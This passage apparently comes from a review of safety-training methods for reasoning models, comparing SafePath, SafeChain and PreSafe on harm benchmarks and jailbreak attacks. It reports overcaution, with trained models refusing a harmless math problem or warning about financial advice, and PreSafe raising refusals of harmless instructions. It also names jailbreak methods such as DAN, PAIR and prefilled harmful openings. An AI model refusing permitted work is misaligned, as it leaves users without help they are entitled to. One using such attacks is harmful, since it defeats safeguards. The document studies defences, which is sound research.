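The training takes very little data and time. R1-7B was trained on 400 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. R1-8B was trained on 40 harmful prompts and 40 math problems with full solutions, which were meant to preserve its reasoning. Training took 4.1 minutes for R1-7B and 1.5 minutes for R1-8B. For R1-8B, even a mix with only eight harmful prompts greatly reduced harmful answers, which suggests that the training draws on caution the model already has.

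The table compares the harm scores with no primer, with the prefilled primer and after training. Lower is safer.

| Model and benchmark | Default | Prefilled primer | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, StrongReject | 49.2 | 14.8 | 10.4 |
| R1-7B, BeaverTails | 41.4 | 22.1 | 12.7 |
| R1-8B, StrongReject | 37.3 | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| R1-8B, BeaverTails | 36.2 | 20.7 | 7.7 |

Training beat prefilling in all four comparisons. The 4.4-point difference for R1-7B on StrongReject could be chance, because the test had only 60 requests. The BeaverTails differences of 9.4 and 13.0 points are far too large to be chance. On R1-8B, SafePath matched ZeroThink's scores of 0.4 and 7.8 but left the model able to think.

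Prefilling inserts the primer every time. If training only taught the model to write the same primer, SafePath could at best match prefilling. It did better, so training must also have changed what the model writes after the primer.

After training, the model repeats the primer, although the training only put it at the start. R1-8B wrote it an average of 0.22 times per problem on MATH500, 1.71 times per request on StrongReject and more than eight times per prompt under PAIR. When a user asked for an essay justifying racial discrimination, the model repeated the primer several times as its reasoning approached harmful content.

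Jeung and colleagues see this as the model checking its own reasoning under pressure. The counts fit that explanation, but they don't show that the repeats prevent harm. Training may have made the sentence more likely after any alarming text, and jailbreaks produce more alarming text. Deleting the repeats and letting the model continue from the same points would show whether they prevent harm.

### SafePath under jailbreaks

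Jeung and colleagues also compared SafePath with two larger kinds of training. The first, Direct Refusal, trains the model to open its thoughts with "I should not answer this question!" and then refuse. The second uses SafeChain, a set of about 40,000 prompts that Jiang and colleagues compiled, with complete chains of thought and answers written by R1-70B. They kept a prompt only if a safety classifier rated all five of R1-70B's responses safe. Training R1-8B on SafeChain took 462 minutes, about 300 times as long as SafePath.

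These are the attack success rates on R1-8B, in percent:

| Attack | Default | Direct Refusal | SafeChain | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, role-play prompts collected online | 82.7 | 66.7 | 57.0 | 5.7 |
| PAIR | 95.0 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 26.3 |
| Jailbreak Trigger, 13 kinds of attack | 50.8 | 38.8 | 35.5 | 2.0 |
| Requests translated into nine languages | 16.4 | 19.3 | 62.9 | 1.2 |
| Harmful opening prefilled in the thoughts | 18.1 | 25.7 | 15.9 | 8.6 |

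SafePath had the lowest rate of harmful compliance on every attack. Familiarity with jailbreaks can't fully explain its lead over SafeChain, because the prompts for both came from WildJailbreak. PAIR still succeeded against SafePath on 21 of 80 requests, even though each attack had only three rounds to refine its prompt.

The last attack is less informative than the others. It prefills "Okay, let's provide clear instructions to assist the user" and uses 1,000 BeaverTails questions. The undefended R1-8B had a harm rate of 36.2% on BeaverTails without this opening, twice its rate with it. Unless the two tests were scored differently, the opening made the undefended model safer.

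These jailbreak tests didn't include the prefilled primer, so they can't show how much of SafePath's resistance comes from training and how much comes from the primer itself.

### Why trained refusal phrases failed

A model can also write its trained phrase in response to harmless prompts. R1-8B's count of 0.22 on MATH500 means it used the primer on up to 22% of the math problems, so it matters what happens when a phrase appears by mistake.

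The two blunter openings that Jeung and colleagues trained into R1-8B show the risk. With the same settings as SafePath, CautionPath ("I think it's a harmful request") and RefusalPath ("I can't answer this question for safety reasons") cost far more accuracy:

| Training | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 44.4 | 53.3 |
| SafePath | 84.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| CautionPath | 47.6 | 41.4 | 30.0 |
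| RefusalPath | 75.8 | 42.9 | 36.7 |

CautionPath lost 214 correct answers on MATH500, and RefusalPath lost 73. The SafePath model solved the problem about gelato prices despite its safety sentence. On the same problem, the CautionPath model declined to help, and the RefusalPath model wrote that it must avoid giving financial advice.

CautionPath did more damage than RefusalPath, which is odd because CautionPath doesn't explicitly refuse. Its phrase may have appeared on more of the math problems, but Jeung and colleagues report that frequency only for SafePath.

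SafePath also lowered R1-8B's MATH500 score, by 6.4 points (32 problems), compared with 9.8 points for the prefilled primer. R1-7B's score barely fell, from 94.8% to 94.4%, even though this training included no math problems. R1-8B seems to be sensitive to the primer whether it is prefilled or trained in.

### An outside test of SafePath

Chen and colleagues compared SafePath with PreSafe, their own training method, on R1-7B. They used 313 StrongReject requests and 250 WildJailbreak prompts, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge. The first two columns give attack success and the last two give accuracy, all in percent.

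| Training | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 | 50.0 |
| SafeChain | 45.2 | 48.0 | 90.2 | 46.7 |
| SafePath | 25.6 | 32.8 | 90.4 | 48.8 |
| PreSafe | 5.4 | 18.8 | 90.7 | 46.0 |

This supports two of Jeung and colleagues' claims, that SafePath was safer than SafeChain and that it barely changed R1-7B's accuracy. Chen and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had no reason to make SafePath look good.

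However, SafePath improved safety less here than in the original paper. It removed 61% of successful attacks on StrongReject, while Jeung and colleagues reported a 79% drop in R1-7B's harm score. A different judge and more requests could explain the gap. Nearly a third of the WildJailbreak prompts still succeeded against SafePath, although its training prompts came from the same collection.

The comparison omits the untrained primer, which cut R1-7B's StrongReject score by 70% in Jeung and colleagues' test. Only their results therefore support the claim that training beats prefilling.

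### Deciding before the thoughts begin

PreSafe takes a different approach from SafePath. It trains the model to decide whether to refuse before it starts thinking, in four stages:

1. Chen and colleagues send queries to two safer teachers, DeepSeek-V3 and R1-7B with its chain of thought off, and record which ones they refuse.
2. A small text classifier learns to predict these refusals. It then assigns a probability of refusal to each of about 8,000 training queries, of which 5,000 are harmful and 3,000 harmless.
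3. During fine-tuning, an extra linear layer learns to predict this probability from the reasoning model's internal representation of the prompt. The model also learns to refuse harmful queries without thinking and to answer harmless ones with its usual chain of thought.
4. Chen and colleagues remove the extra layer, so the finished model runs at its normal speed.

The loss combines the two parts of the fine-tuning:

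*L* = *L*_task + 0.5 × *L*_align

The first term trains the refusals and answers, and the second trains the prediction. Removing the second term raised attack success against R1-7B from 5.4% to 11.2% on StrongReject and from 18.8% to 53.6% on WildJailbreak. Ordinary refusal training was enough for most direct requests, but the prediction made a large difference when requests were disguised.

In another version, each model learned only from itself with thinking turned off. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, R1-7B's attack success rate after training was 3.4% on StrongReject and 24.4% on WildJailbreak. Before training, the model had almost the same rates when it skipped its thoughts, 3.1% and 24.8%, but it solved 19.3% of the AIME problems that way, compared with 46.0% after training. In effect, the model had learned to screen requests itself and to skip its thoughts only when it refused.

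PreSafe also suggests that trained refusals don't always damage reasoning. It trained R1-7B to refuse immediately, yet the model's MATH-500 score didn't fall. CautionPath and RefusalPath used only 40 math problems to show the model when not to refuse, whereas PreSafe used 3,000 harmless queries. The refusal phrases might have done much less damage with more harmless examples.

PreSafe still causes some unnecessary refusals. Chen and colleagues tested it on 500 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general collection not designed to provoke refusals. R1-7B refused 57 after training, up from 20, while R1-14B refused 44, up from 39. The test didn't include SafePath, so it is unclear whether its weaker protection comes with fewer refusals of everyday requests.
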